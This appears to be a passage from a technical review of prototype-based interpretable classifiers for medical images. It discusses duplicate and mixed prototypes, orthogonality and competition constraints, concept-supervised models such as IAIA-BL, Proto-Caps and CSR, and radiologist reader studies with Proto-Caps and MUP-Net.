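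### Duplicates and useful variants

Some repetition is useful. The same type of mass can look different in dense and fatty breasts, in the two standard views, or at different sizes. A separate prototype for each appearance could help the model recognise the finding in more patients. These prototypes would rarely match the same image, so the model wouldn't count the finding twice, as it does when two prototypes match the same spot in the same images.

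Nauta and colleagues tested for this difference in their 2020 study of ProtoPNet on birds. The model had ten prototypes for each of 200 species, which makes 45 pairs per species and 9,000 pairs in total. They first measured the distance between the two vectors in each pair:

- In 63 pairs the distance was zero, so the prototypes were identical. Projection probably caused this by replacing both vectors with the same training patch.
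- In another 93 pairs the distance was greater than zero but below 0.15, a threshold they chose because prototypes that close looked alike.

They then compared what the two prototypes in each of the 93 similar pairs responded to. Each prototype had five scores from the altered photographs (for hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture), and they calculated the distance between the two sets of scores. If two prototypes scored 1.0 and 0.3 for hue and the same on everything else, the distance would be 0.7.

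Most of the prototype pairs that looked alike also had similar scores, which suggests that one prototype in each pair was redundant. In a few pairs, the scores differed by about 0.7, so the two prototypes depended on different properties. Nauta and colleagues regard the prototypes in these pairs as complementary.

Only 1.7% of the 9,000 pairs were identical or similar. This is far from the complete collapse Jia and colleagues describe, although the figure depends on the threshold, and the model was trained for only 30 epochs. Mammography models may have more duplicates because they have far more prototypes per class.

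The test also covers only pairs that the network encodes similarly, so it can't find two prototypes that a radiologist would call the same but the network places far apart. Two prototypes that both depend on texture may still respond to different textures. And Nauta and colleagues didn't remove the seemingly redundant prototypes to check whether the predictions stayed the same.

In medical image classifiers, comparing which images two prototypes match, and where in each image, could help distinguish duplicates from variants. Suppose two prototypes for spiculated masses each have a high presence score in 100 mammograms. If 90 of these mammograms are the same and the matched regions overlap, the prototypes are probably duplicates. If only five are the same, and one prototype matches mostly dense breasts while the other matches mostly fatty ones, they are probably variants.

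### Spreading, merging and pruning

BRAIxProtoPNet++ takes each prototype from a different training image, which avoids the exact copies that ProtoPNet can produce during projection. This rule may have contributed to the model's better uniqueness and coverage. But two prototypes can still show the same type of lesion in different patients. They can even show the same lesion, because CBIS-DDSM includes two views of many breasts as separate images. In the run that Pathak's group describes, the model still had about four relevant prototypes per category.

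*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes other methods that reduce the number of prototypes by merging or sharing them. ProtoPShare starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges similar prototypes step by step, so that several classes can use the same one. ProtoPool learns a common pool of prototypes. Each class has a fixed number of slots, and training gradually assigns one prototype from the pool to each slot. An extra loss discourages a class from choosing the same prototype for two slots. But this loss compares the assignments, not the prototypes themselves, so a class could still fill two slots with different prototypes that encode the same pattern.

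Sharing prototypes between classes suits medical findings in that a shared prototype can represent masses in general without belonging to either class. But merging prototypes risks combining patterns that clinicians would keep apart.

The evidence on this risk comes from bird images and is mixed. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) compiles results in which ProtoPShare scored 9.9 out of 100 for consistency and ProtoPNet scored 28.3. Consistency measures whether a prototype keeps matching the same annotated part. However, *Personalized Interpretability* reports almost the same purity for the two models (0.43 and 0.44), with ProtoPShare's accuracy 4.5 points lower.

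PIP-Net's sparse weights remove many prototypes without merging any. In the mammography model, 88% of the possible prototypes had no weight for either class. This shortens the explanation, but duplicates can remain because training keeps prototypes that help the prediction, and a duplicate can help as much as the original. Pruning can also remove the only prototype for a rare finding, which may be one reason for PIP-Net's low coverage.

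Researchers can also add a diversity penalty, a loss that rises when two prototypes of a class are similar. This discourages duplicates but doesn't rule them out. If a second copy of a strong pattern lowers the classification error by more than it raises the penalty, training will keep the copy. Jia and colleagues argue that this often happens and that the model needs a strict rule instead.

### Prototypes at right angles

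Jia and colleagues' model, AMP, requires the prototypes of a class to be orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other in feature space. Each prototype is a vector of length 1, and the dot product of any two is 0. If U is the matrix whose columns are the prototypes, the requirement is UᵀU = I, where I is the identity matrix. Two identical vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 1, so training can't produce an exact copy of a prototype within a class.

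AMP starts with ten prototypes per class and gives each one a capacity, a weight that training can reduce to exactly zero, so it doesn't have to use a fixed number of them. After training, most bird photographs activated three prototypes, and most car photographs activated four.

Two prototypes can match the same spot even if they are at right angles to each other. Suppose the features at one location have a component of 0.7 along each of two such prototypes. AMP squares these values, so each prototype contributes 0.49 and the total is 0.98. If both prototypes were rotated by 45 degrees, one could contribute all 0.98 and the other nothing. They would still be at right angles, and the total would be the same if they had equal capacities. The class score at that location therefore doesn't determine whether the explanation shows one finding or two.

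Jia and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and add two penalties, one that concentrates each prototype's response in a small area and one that reduces the overlap between responses. Without the right-angle rule, AMP's consistency on birds fell from 76.8 to 65.0 and its accuracy from 88.4% to 85.2%. Without the overlap penalty, consistency fell only to 74.6. Fifty participants rated AMP's explanations above those of ProtoPNet and TesNet on measures that included the diversity of the parts. But the study doesn't report how often two prototypes matched the same place.

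Carretero and colleagues measured this directly. Their model, OPAL, assigns five fixed directions to each class, all at right angles, and trains the network to align images with them. As in PIP-Net, a softmax makes the prototypes compete for every location. The collapse score for an image is:

collapse = 1 − (number of different locations − 1) / (number of prototypes − 1)

If the five prototypes have their best matches at five different locations, the score is 0. If all five match best at the same location, it is 1. If they match best at three locations, it is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Carretero and colleagues compared the full model with a version that kept the orthogonal directions but dropped the competition:

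| Images | Collapse without competition | Collapse with competition | Accuracy without competition | Accuracy with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 77.3% | 1.7% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| Cars | 78.7% | 1.4% | 85.5% | 90.3% |
| Cats and dogs | 93.2% | 1.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Dogs | 93.6% | 4.9% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Flowers | 72.1% | 0.1% | 94.0% | 96.1% |

A collapse of 93% means the five prototypes pointed to an average of about 1.3 locations. OPAL's directions were orthogonal in both versions, so orthogonality alone did not prevent the collapse. The result doesn't transfer directly to AMP, because AMP applies the orthogonality rule to the vectors it compares with the image features, while OPAL applies it to the model's outputs. OPAL's network can learn to produce similar outputs for two directions.

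The table also shows that accuracy is a poor indicator of duplicated prototypes. On both sets of pet photographs, the collapsed version was slightly more accurate than the full one, though the differences are about the size of the variation between training runs.

OPAL could cause new problems in medicine because its training pushes each image to match all five prototypes of its class equally. An image's similarity to its class is 1 if the evidence is spread evenly across the prototypes, but about 0.45 (1/√5) if it all falls on one. This suits birds of one species, which all have a head, wings and a tail. But one cancer may appear only as a mass and another only as calcifications, and training would push the model to detect both signs in each.

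When Carretero's group increased the number of prototypes per class from five to ten, some began to match the background. Making prototypes compete for locations could similarly turn duplicates into prototypes of normal tissue in a mammogram with one small lesion.

### Different locations and the same finding

A low collapse score means that the prototypes match different places, but they may still represent the same clinical concept. OPAL divides an image into 49 cells, and a large spiculated mass might cover several of them. Five prototypes that each matched a different part of the mass's edge would have a collapse score of 0, even though a radiologist would see one finding.

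The opposite error is just as likely, because the shape and margin of a small mass occupy the same part of the image. A prototype for irregular shape and another for spiculated margins would count as collapsed if they matched best in the same cell, and competition would make the model less likely to learn both. Calcifications inside a mass cause the same problem.

OPAL's own results on birds show the gap between location and meaning. Its prototypes almost never shared a location, yet its consistency was only 50.5, about the same as PIP-Net's 49.8. (These scores aren't comparable with AMP's, because the two papers give very different values even for plain ProtoPNet, 28.3 and 56.0.)

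Distances between vectors have a similar weakness. Schlinge and colleagues published an open-source library of 22 metrics for part-prototype models, 13 of them new, and applied it to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on photographs of birds, cars and animals. The library measures how much prototypes differ using the five that match an image most strongly. One metric is the average cosine distance between prototypes of the same class, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. Any model with AMP's strict rule would automatically score 1, whatever its prototypes show.

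A second metric applies the same formula to the image features that match the prototypes best. Suppose the prototypes of a class are 1 apart on average but the matching features are only 0.1 apart. The prototypes then differ from one another but respond to nearly the same thing in the images. Other metrics in this group compare the locations of the matches. None of the metrics in this group uses annotations, so they can't show whether two distant features are two findings or two appearances of one finding. The library has a separate consistency metric that uses annotated parts.

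For mammograms, uniqueness is still the closest of these measures to a clinical standard because it compares named categories. Like relevance, it would be more convincing if it required five lesions in ten patches, but all five should have to be in the same category.

### One prototype for several findings

Too few prototypes can cause the opposite problem, where one prototype represents several concepts. For example, Pathak's group found masses and calcifications mixed in the same prototype. Merging similar prototypes could create more of these mixtures.

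*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a way for users to split PIP-Net prototypes that mix two concepts. The user labels each of a prototype's top patches "concept A", "concept B" or "something else". The method then copies the prototype, so the model briefly has two prototypes that encode the same pattern. It freezes the rest of the network and trains the original to respond to the concept A patches and the copy to the concept B patches. It also trains both to respond weakly to regions that belong to other prototypes. Finally, it adjusts the two prototypes' weights for each class.

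Because a model can have hundreds of prototypes, an algorithm first suggests which ones to split. It groups each prototype's patches by feature similarity and looks for prototypes with at least two separate groups of two or more patches. It ranks the prototypes whose groups differ most first.

The researchers tested the method with 54 people recruited online, 18 for each of three sets of photographs. Each participant saw the ten prototypes that the algorithm considered most mixed:

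| Photographs | Judged mixed before the split | Judged more consistent after it | Agreement between users on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

In a separate test with automatic splitting, the purity of the ten selected bird prototypes rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Purity is measured using annotated bird parts, so the increase supports the participants' impression without relying on their judgment. The participants' ratings are weaker evidence, because people judged splits that they had defined themselves and had no sham split for comparison. More extensive splitting may reduce accuracy, which fell on a set of artificial bird images as the number of split prototypes increased.

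The researchers suggest that users agreed so little on cats and dogs because some of those prototypes contained more than two concepts. The method splits a prototype into only two parts at a time, although a user could repeat the split.

Applying this method to medical images is still future work, but the mammography prototype with masses and calcifications looks like a suitable case. A radiologist could label the masses A and the calcifications B. The effort seems manageable for a small model. The participants took 6 to 10 minutes for ten prototypes. At that pace, the 48 prototypes in one of the PIP-Net runs on mammograms would take about 30 to 50 minutes, and ProtoPNet's 400 would take 4 to 7 hours.

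Radiologists would have to agree on how finely to split a prototype. One might divide a prototype of masses by margin, another might divide it by shape, and a third might leave it whole because all the patches show masses. Splitting it by a difference irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as image brightness, would turn one sound prototype into two that a colleague would call duplicates.

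## Models taught clinical concepts

A radiologist who splits a mixed prototype is repairing a model that learned from diagnoses alone. Concept supervision tries to prevent the problem by training the model with expert labels for findings or attributes in addition to the diagnosis, so that each prototype belongs to a named clinical concept from the start. Barnett's group did this in 2021 for the margins of breast masses with IAIA-BL. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025), in *Proto-Caps*, did it for nodules in CT scans of the lungs. Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, did it for chest X-rays and skin images with a network called CSR. The three models need different labels:

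| Model | Labels besides the diagnosis | What the training loss adds |
|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | margin type of each mass; detailed marks on 30 images | a penalty for matches outside the marked area |
| Proto-Caps | eight appearance scores per nodule; its outline | errors in the scores and the outline; distances to prototypes with the right and wrong scores |
| CSR | which findings the image contains, but not where | a penalty when an example of one finding resembles the prototypes of another |

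### Keeping matches inside a radiologist's marks

Barnett and colleagues had 1,136 annotated mammogram images from 484 patients. On 30 of them, a radiologist marked the parts of the margin that indicate its type, circling the most prominent features and drawing lines along the rest.

The new part of the training is the fine-annotation loss, which multiplies a prototype's similarity map by a mask that is 0 in the marked area and 1 elsewhere. If a prototype for spiculated margins has a similarity of 3 on the marked spicules and 2 on healthy tissue nearby, the mask removes the 3 and only the 2 adds to the loss. On the same image, the loss penalises prototypes of other margin types, such as circumscribed margins, wherever they match, even in the marked area. *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* explains that on images with only a rough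 mark, the loss penalises matches outside the lesion as a whole.

This treats each mass as having a single type of margin. If a mass is spiculated on one side and circumscribed on the other, the training penalises the circumscribed prototype for a match that a radiologist would accept.

Barnett and colleagues report that the model classified margins as accurately as a black-box network trained on the same data, and that the detailed marks improved its performance and its explanations. They also replaced ProtoPNet's single best match with the average of several strong matches, which they say greatly improved performance.

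Localization was easier than in Pathak's evaluation because IAIA-BL receives a crop around the lesion instead of a whole mammogram. The loss controls where the similarity map is high but not which pixels influence the score there. A successor, *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), learns prototypes at several scales to capture finer details of the margin.

### A prototype for each attribute of a nodule

Proto-Caps uses LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest CT scans. Up to four radiologists scored each lung nodule's malignancy from 1 to 5 and rated eight attributes, including its roundness, margin sharpness and spiculation. Gallée and colleagues kept nodules that at least three radiologists had identified, and averaged the scores for each attribute.

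The network represents each attribute by a capsule, a group of 16 numbers. Each attribute has 16 prototypes for every possible score. Training first reduces errors in the predicted malignancy, attribute scores and outline. It then adds two loss terms similar to ProtoPNet's cluster and separation terms, but based on attribute scores instead of diagnosis. If a nodule has a spiculation score of 4, these terms move its spiculation capsule toward the nearest prototype for "spiculation 4" and away from those for other scores.

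For a new nodule, the model finds the nearest prototype for each attribute, takes that prototype's score, and predicts malignancy from the eight selected prototypes. The user sees the attribute's name and score with each prototype, but the picture shows a whole nodule. A radiologist has to find the relevant feature in it, such as spicules, and Gallée and colleagues report no test of localization for individual attributes. The picture is also only the training example nearest to the prototype, because their preferred version, unlike ProtoPNet, doesn't replace the prototype vector with the example's own vector.

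Proto-Caps predicted malignancy to within one point for 93.1% of nodules, compared with 86.4% for X-Caps, an earlier model that predicts attributes but has no prototypes. It predicted the attributes to within one point in 92.2% of cases on average. The one-point margin is lenient, since a model that always predicted 3 would be right about every nodule rated 2, 3 or 4. The attribute labels had little effect on malignancy accuracy, which was 92.4% without them.

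Gallée and colleagues also tested whether the explanations reflect the decision. They used the correctness of the attribute predictions to predict whether the malignancy prediction was correct, and succeeded 94.1% of the time. They call this a strong relationship, but always answering "correct" would have succeeded 93.1% of the time, because the malignancy prediction was correct for 93.1% of nodules.

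Their second, more informative test compared how heavily the attribute score and the malignancy prediction weight each number in a capsule, and found an average correlation of 0.62. The two predictions therefore use much of the same information, but not all of it. The spiculation score needs only one combination of the 16 numbers in its capsule, so other combinations can carry something else that helps predict malignancy.

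The results were less even on CheXpert, where software extracted the training labels from radiology reports. The AUC for telling normal from abnormal X-rays was 0.874, close to the 0.879 of a comparison model. Accuracy for individual findings ranged from 48% for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the central part of the chest) to 100% for fractures. A model can be highly accurate on a rare finding by nearly always answering "no", so these figures don't show which findings the prototypes represent well.

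### Named findings without marked locations

CSR needs to know only which findings are in an image. It learns where they are in four steps:

1. A network learns to detect each finding and produces a map of where the evidence for it seems to be.
2. For each finding in an image, the model averages the features at all locations, weighted by the map: v = Σ aᵤFᵤ, where Fᵤ is the feature vector at location u and the weights aᵤ add up to 1. The result is one vector for, say, "fluid in the lung" in that X-ray.
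3. The model learns a set of prototypes for each finding, 100 in these experiments, from all such vectors.
4. It replaces each prototype with the nearest real example, and classifies new images by their highest similarity to each prototype.

Step 3 uses a contrastive loss. Apart from a small added margin, it is

ℓ = −log[exp(λs) / Σ exp(λsₖ)],

where s is the example's similarity to the prototypes of its own finding, sₖ is its similarity to those of finding k, and λ is a constant. With λ = 10 and only two findings, similarities of 0.8 to the right one and 0.6 to the wrong one give a loss of 0.13. If both are 0.7, the loss is 0.69.

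Huy and colleagues compared CSR with models that learn from the diagnosis alone and with a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named findings and computes the diagnosis only from them. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a model detects with the share of its detections that are right. The last column shows how often the strongest point of the explanation fell inside a marked tuberculosis lesion:

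| Model | F1, tuberculosis X-rays | F1, other chest X-rays | F1, skin images | Point inside the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (best version) | 94.1 | 41.4 | 38.5 | 8.8% |
| PIP-Net | 94.0 | 45.1 | 69.9 | 19.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 88.6 | 50.1 | 45.5 | 55.1% |
| CSR | 94.4 | 54.6 | 71.5 | 60.9% |
| CSR after a doctor's review | 94.0 | not tested | not tested | 79.5% |

Most of the improvement in localization seems to come from the concept labels, because the bottleneck model has no prototypes and still reached 55.1%. The prototypes helped more with diagnosis.

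The last row shows that a prototype with a clinical name can still encode a shortcut. A doctor reviewed the tuberculosis model's 1,400 prototypes and removed 14, and the hit rate rose by almost 19 points. Removing so few could have such a large effect because the test uses only the prototype that contributes most to "tuberculosis" in each image. Huy and colleagues suggest that the original model's slightly higher F1 may have come partly from shortcuts.

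Khanbayov and colleagues built their own version of CSR, tested it on the same collection of tuberculosis X-rays, and got far lower hit rates. Over three training runs, the average was 7.7% for CSR, 5.5% for a concept bottleneck model and 5.3% for PIP-Net. Their version used three findings instead of Huy's 14 and a different training protocol. Since the rates fell for all three kinds of model, much of the gap must come from the setup or the scoring. But CSR's lead over PIP-Net also shrank from 41 points to about 2, so it is unclear how much concept labels help.

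Naming a model's concepts makes it easier to correct. If CSR's output includes an enlarged heart but the doctor sees a normal one, the doctor can reject that finding, and the model sets all similarity scores for that finding to zero. When a medical student did this for images the model was uncertain about, F1 rose from 94.4 to 95.1.

### Nodules with known attributes

Named prototypes are hard to score on real images because the attribute values they are scored against are raters' opinions. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program that draws abstract grey shapes resembling lung nodules. Six settings determine each shape, and a fixed rule converts them into a diagnosis from 1 to 5, so the correct values are exact and don't depend on raters.

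The group trained Proto-Caps and HierViT, a related model built on a vision transformer, on 1,800 images and tested them on 500. For each attribute, they compared the value of the selected prototype with the true value of the test image. They counted a difference of up to one point as correct, except for internal structure, which is either present or absent. They also checked the diagnosis each model computed from the selected prototypes.

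| Attribute | Proto-Caps | HierViT |
|---|---|---|
| Roundness | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| Spiculation | 91.5% | 99.8% |
| Edge sharpness | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Size | 86.3% | 96.0% |
| Intensity | 99.5% | 100% |
| Internal structure | 97.9% | 96.4% |
| Diagnosis from the prototypes | 98.8% | 97.7% |

If the five values of an attribute were equally common, always showing a prototype with a value of 3 would score 60%. Both models did much better than that. The score shows that the displayed shape has about the right spiculation, but not that the model chose the shape because of its spiculation.

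The program can also vary one attribute while keeping everything else fixed. When spiculation went from its minimum to its maximum, HierViT's predicted diagnosis rose by 1.63 points on average, close to the correct 1.4. The rule gives oval shapes a higher diagnosis score than round ones when there is no internal structure, and a lower score when there is. The tested models followed this rule only for shapes without internal structure. A model can therefore select prototypes with the right roundness and still use roundness wrongly in the diagnosis.

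HierViT's heat maps followed the outline of the nodule but only loosely matched the area relevant to each attribute. This observation comes from a few example images.

Gallée and colleagues caution that results on these shapes don't transfer directly to real nodules, because the attributes aren't medically complete or valid. A model that can't apply a simple rule to clean shapes with perfect labels is unlikely to apply it when nodules touch blood vessels and radiologists disagree. A high score is probably weaker evidence about real images than a failure is, because the shapes contain no scanner differences or other hidden shortcuts unless someone adds them.

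The most useful test for prototypes would be to change only a shape's size and see whether the model selects a different prototype for roundness. The paper doesn't report that test, but the program makes it easy to run.

### Expensive labels and missing signs

Concept supervision can work with few expert labels, which matters because a common objection is that they are too expensive. IAIA-BL needed detailed marks on only 30 images. Gallée's group also trained Proto-Caps with attribute labels for 1% of the training data, or 190 samples. Malignancy accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 93.1% with all the labels, and accuracy for most attributes was about the same or higher.

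Accuracy on margins rose from 86.7% with all the labels to 91.1% with 1% of them. Fewer labels shouldn't make a model better, so the difference may reflect the lenient scoring or variation between runs. The 190 samples were slices from fewer than 190 nodules, and the other 99% of the data still had malignancy ratings and outlines. Even so, the result suggests that a hospital with many diagnosed images would not need to describe all of them.

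Disagreement among experts is harder to fix with a smaller sample. If three radiologists rate a nodule's spiculation 1, 1 and 4, the average is 2, which none of them gave. A prototype for "spiculation 2" can then stand for slight spiculation or for a dispute about whether there is any. Proto-Caps keeps the full spread of the ratings for malignancy but not for the attributes. In IAIA-BL, a single radiologist made the detailed marks, and another radiologist might have marked other parts of the margin.

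The labels also limit what a model can represent. IAIA-BL computes malignancy from the margin scores alone, so it can't use the shape of a mass even when the shape is suspicious. Radiologists who used Proto-Caps pointed out that it leaves out the nodule's position in the lung, which they consider in practice.

Gallée and colleagues added capsules without attribute labels to leave room for other signs. Malignancy accuracy fell from 93.1% to 78.9% with four extra capsules, 90.4% with eight and 89.0% with sixteen. The drop probably reflects a problem in training, because the larger models could in principle have ignored the extra capsules. It doesn't mean that the eight attributes cover everything relevant.

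Khanbayov's group tested a way to add a finding later from a single labelled image. On the tuberculosis X-rays, the new prototypes' strongest match fell inside the lesion in 6.8% of cases, about 41% of the rate with full training. On a larger chest X-ray collection, adding a finding lowered F1 by up to 6.7 points and changed the dominant finding in 19–46% of the areas marked for other findings. Even if the method worked better, someone would have to recognise and name a new sign before adding it. A model without concept labels could in principle discover a sign nobody has described, although clinicians would then have to work out what it is.

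### Checking whether the name fits

The 14 prototypes that the doctor removed from CSR had clinical names but encoded something irrelevant. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*. They argue that labels can't guarantee that a learned concept means what its name suggests, because the network may predict it from the background or an accompanying artefact. Users of an ordinary concept bottleneck model can't check this.

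Colamonaco and colleagues' model first cuts an image into parts with a segmentation network and compares each part with a set of prototypes. Each prototype has a picture and a list of concepts, which together form a row in a "concept alignment table". A part gets its concepts from the prototypes it resembles. For example, if a part has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for two prototypes whose probabilities for "spiculated" are 0.9 and 0.2, the part's probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, so the model treats the concept as present.

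Only this yes-or-no answer goes into the diagnosis. A graded score can also carry information about the diagnosis that has nothing to do with the concept, a problem known as concept leakage. IAIA-BL is vulnerable to leakage because it computes malignancy from graded margin scores.

The design also limits how much information a prototype can carry that its picture doesn't show. The model converts each prototype into a picture and the picture back into a vector, and uses only that second vector, so anything missing from the picture is lost. Halfway through training, it replaces each prototype with the closest real image part, so that the pictures are realistic. When it examines part of an image, it masks the rest so that pixels elsewhere can't influence the result. A user who finds a wrong entry in the table can relabel the prototype, delete it or add a new one.

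This is a better check than a name alone, but the user still has to judge a picture. A row with a spiculated mass and the word "spiculated" looks correct even if the model matches the mass by its brightness or compression traces, so an editing test would still be needed.

The approach is also unproven in medicine. Colamonaco and colleagues illustrate it with everyday concepts such as grey hair and stripes, and they make no claim about medical images in their summary of the results. Because the approach uses separate image parts, it may suit a nodule with a clear outline better than a diffuse change in the lung.

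### Six radiologists using Proto-Caps

A named prototype may help clinicians even if nobody has established exactly what it encodes. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists at their own hospital in Ulm to rate the malignancy of 36 lung nodules with help from Proto-Caps. Four were senior, with more than nine years of experience, and two had three years or less.

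Participants saw only the model's malignancy prediction for 12 nodules, also saw attribute scores for another 12, and saw scores and prototypes for the last 12. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong about half of them, far above its usual error rate.

When the model was right, the radiologists were more accurate with explanations, and most accurate with prototypes. When it was wrong, attribute scores made little difference, but adding prototypes lowered their accuracy. The radiologists were on average "rather confident" in correct predictions with or without an explanation, but their confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise with the amount of explanation.

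The study's small size and design make the comparison uncertain. Each display had only six nodules with a correct prediction and six with a wrong one, and the displays used different nodules, so a few difficult ones could have produced the differences. The radiologists also saw single slices with fixed contrast and no patient history, which may have made them more willing to follow the model. Because of this risk, Gallée's group suggests in a later paper using Proto-Caps mainly in development and testing. In clinical practice, it would warn radiologists only when its output suggests they have missed a cancer.

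The radiologists' opinions were more favourable than their results on the wrong cases. Five of the six said the scores tended to help them determine malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. Four felt the prototypes made their work easier. One said the examples can draw attention back to parts of a finding overlooked at first.

### Nine readers of breast ultrasound

In a larger study, *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024) developed and tested MUP-Net on 1,440 breast lesions. They used 70% of the lesions for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Each lesion had three ultrasound images, 4,320 in total: an ordinary greyscale image, one showing blood flow and one showing stiffness. MUP-Net has ten prototypes for each type of image.

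This model uses less concept supervision than the others. Training restricts its prototypes to lesions that look typical of their diagnosis, but doesn't label them with named signs such as an irregular margin. For the greyscale and blood-flow images, benign prototypes come from biopsy-confirmed benign lesions in BI-RADS categories 3 and 4a, and malignant ones come from confirmed cancers in categories 4c and 5. This excludes the ambiguous lesions in category 4b. A radiologist still has to work out what a prototype shows.

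Nine radiologists with 1 to 18 years of experience first assessed 120 lesions alone, half of them malignant. They then saw the model's probability of malignancy, the matching prototypes and each prototype's contribution, and could change their answers. The table shows how often they chose correctly between benign and malignant:

| Readers | Alone | With MUP-Net | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 senior (10 years or more) | 80.8% | 83.3% | +2.5 points |
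| 3 in between (3–5 years) | 74.7% | 79.7% | +5.0 points |
| 3 junior (up to 2 years) | 65.5% | 73.0% | +7.5 points |

The changes in biopsy recommendations were mixed. For benign lesions, six of the nine readers recommended fewer biopsies with the model, one recommended the same number and two recommended more. For malignant lesions, three recommended more, five the same number and one fewer. (The paper's text describes a more favourable result, with seven readers avoiding unnecessary biopsies and eight recommending more for cancers, but its table doesn't support those counts.)

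All readers assessed the lesions first without the model and then with it, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. Yan and colleagues also ran a test in which readers saw only the probability, and report that the full explanations led to better assessments. That comparison is more relevant to the value of the prototypes, but its figures are only in the supplement.

All nine readers gave a positive overall answer when asked whether the system increased their confidence, improved their decisions or both. The most experienced of them had responded positively to the model's risk prediction for only 10.8% of the lesions. The study didn't measure readers' confidence on a scale before and after they used the system.

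When MUP-Net was wrong, most readers rejected its overall prediction and its contribution scores but still agreed that the prototypes corresponded to the lesion. Yan and colleagues see this as a safeguard that can help readers keep to their original decision. But it may also mean that readers couldn't use the resemblance to detect errors, because the prototypes seemed to fit whether the model was right or wrong. The main paper doesn't report accuracy separately for these lesions, so we can't tell from it whether these readers resisted the errors better than the radiologists in Ulm did.

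### Better decisions without understanding

A reader can improve just by following a model that is usually right. MUP-Net detected 75.2% of the cancers in its full test set and correctly classified 91.8% of the benign lesions. At those rates, its accuracy on an equal mix of the two would be about 83.5%. The nine readers averaged 73.7% alone and 78.7% with the model's help. If they had ignored the prototypes and copied the model's answer for a random half of the lesions, their expected accuracy would have been (73.7 + 83.5) / 2 = 78.6%.

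This calculation shows only that they could have improved without understanding the prototypes, not that they copied the model. The Proto-Caps results fit the same explanation. If pictures make radiologists more willing to accept a prediction, their accuracy should rise when the model is right and fall when it is wrong, as it did.

A prototype can also help readers even if it has little to do with the model's calculation. A picture labelled "marked spiculation" may remind a radiologist to check the edge of the nodule again. That can improve the diagnosis even if the model selected the picture based on its brightness, though a textbook illustration might have worked just as well.

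Confidence is even weaker evidence. In the Ulm study, radiologists' confidence tended to rise with the amount of explanation specifically when the prediction was wrong. A radiologist who understood how the model had used the prototypes should sometimes have become less confident, for example if they noticed that the "sharp margin" prototype didn't resemble the patient's nodule.

Researchers could test understanding more directly by asking readers to predict what the model will do. They could show readers a nodule, a prototype and a copy of the nodule edited to have smoother edges, and ask whether the model will rate the copy as less similar to the prototype. They could also replace the real prototypes with random images that have the same labels. If readers make the same decisions with the same confidence, the specific prototypes the model used weren't helping them.
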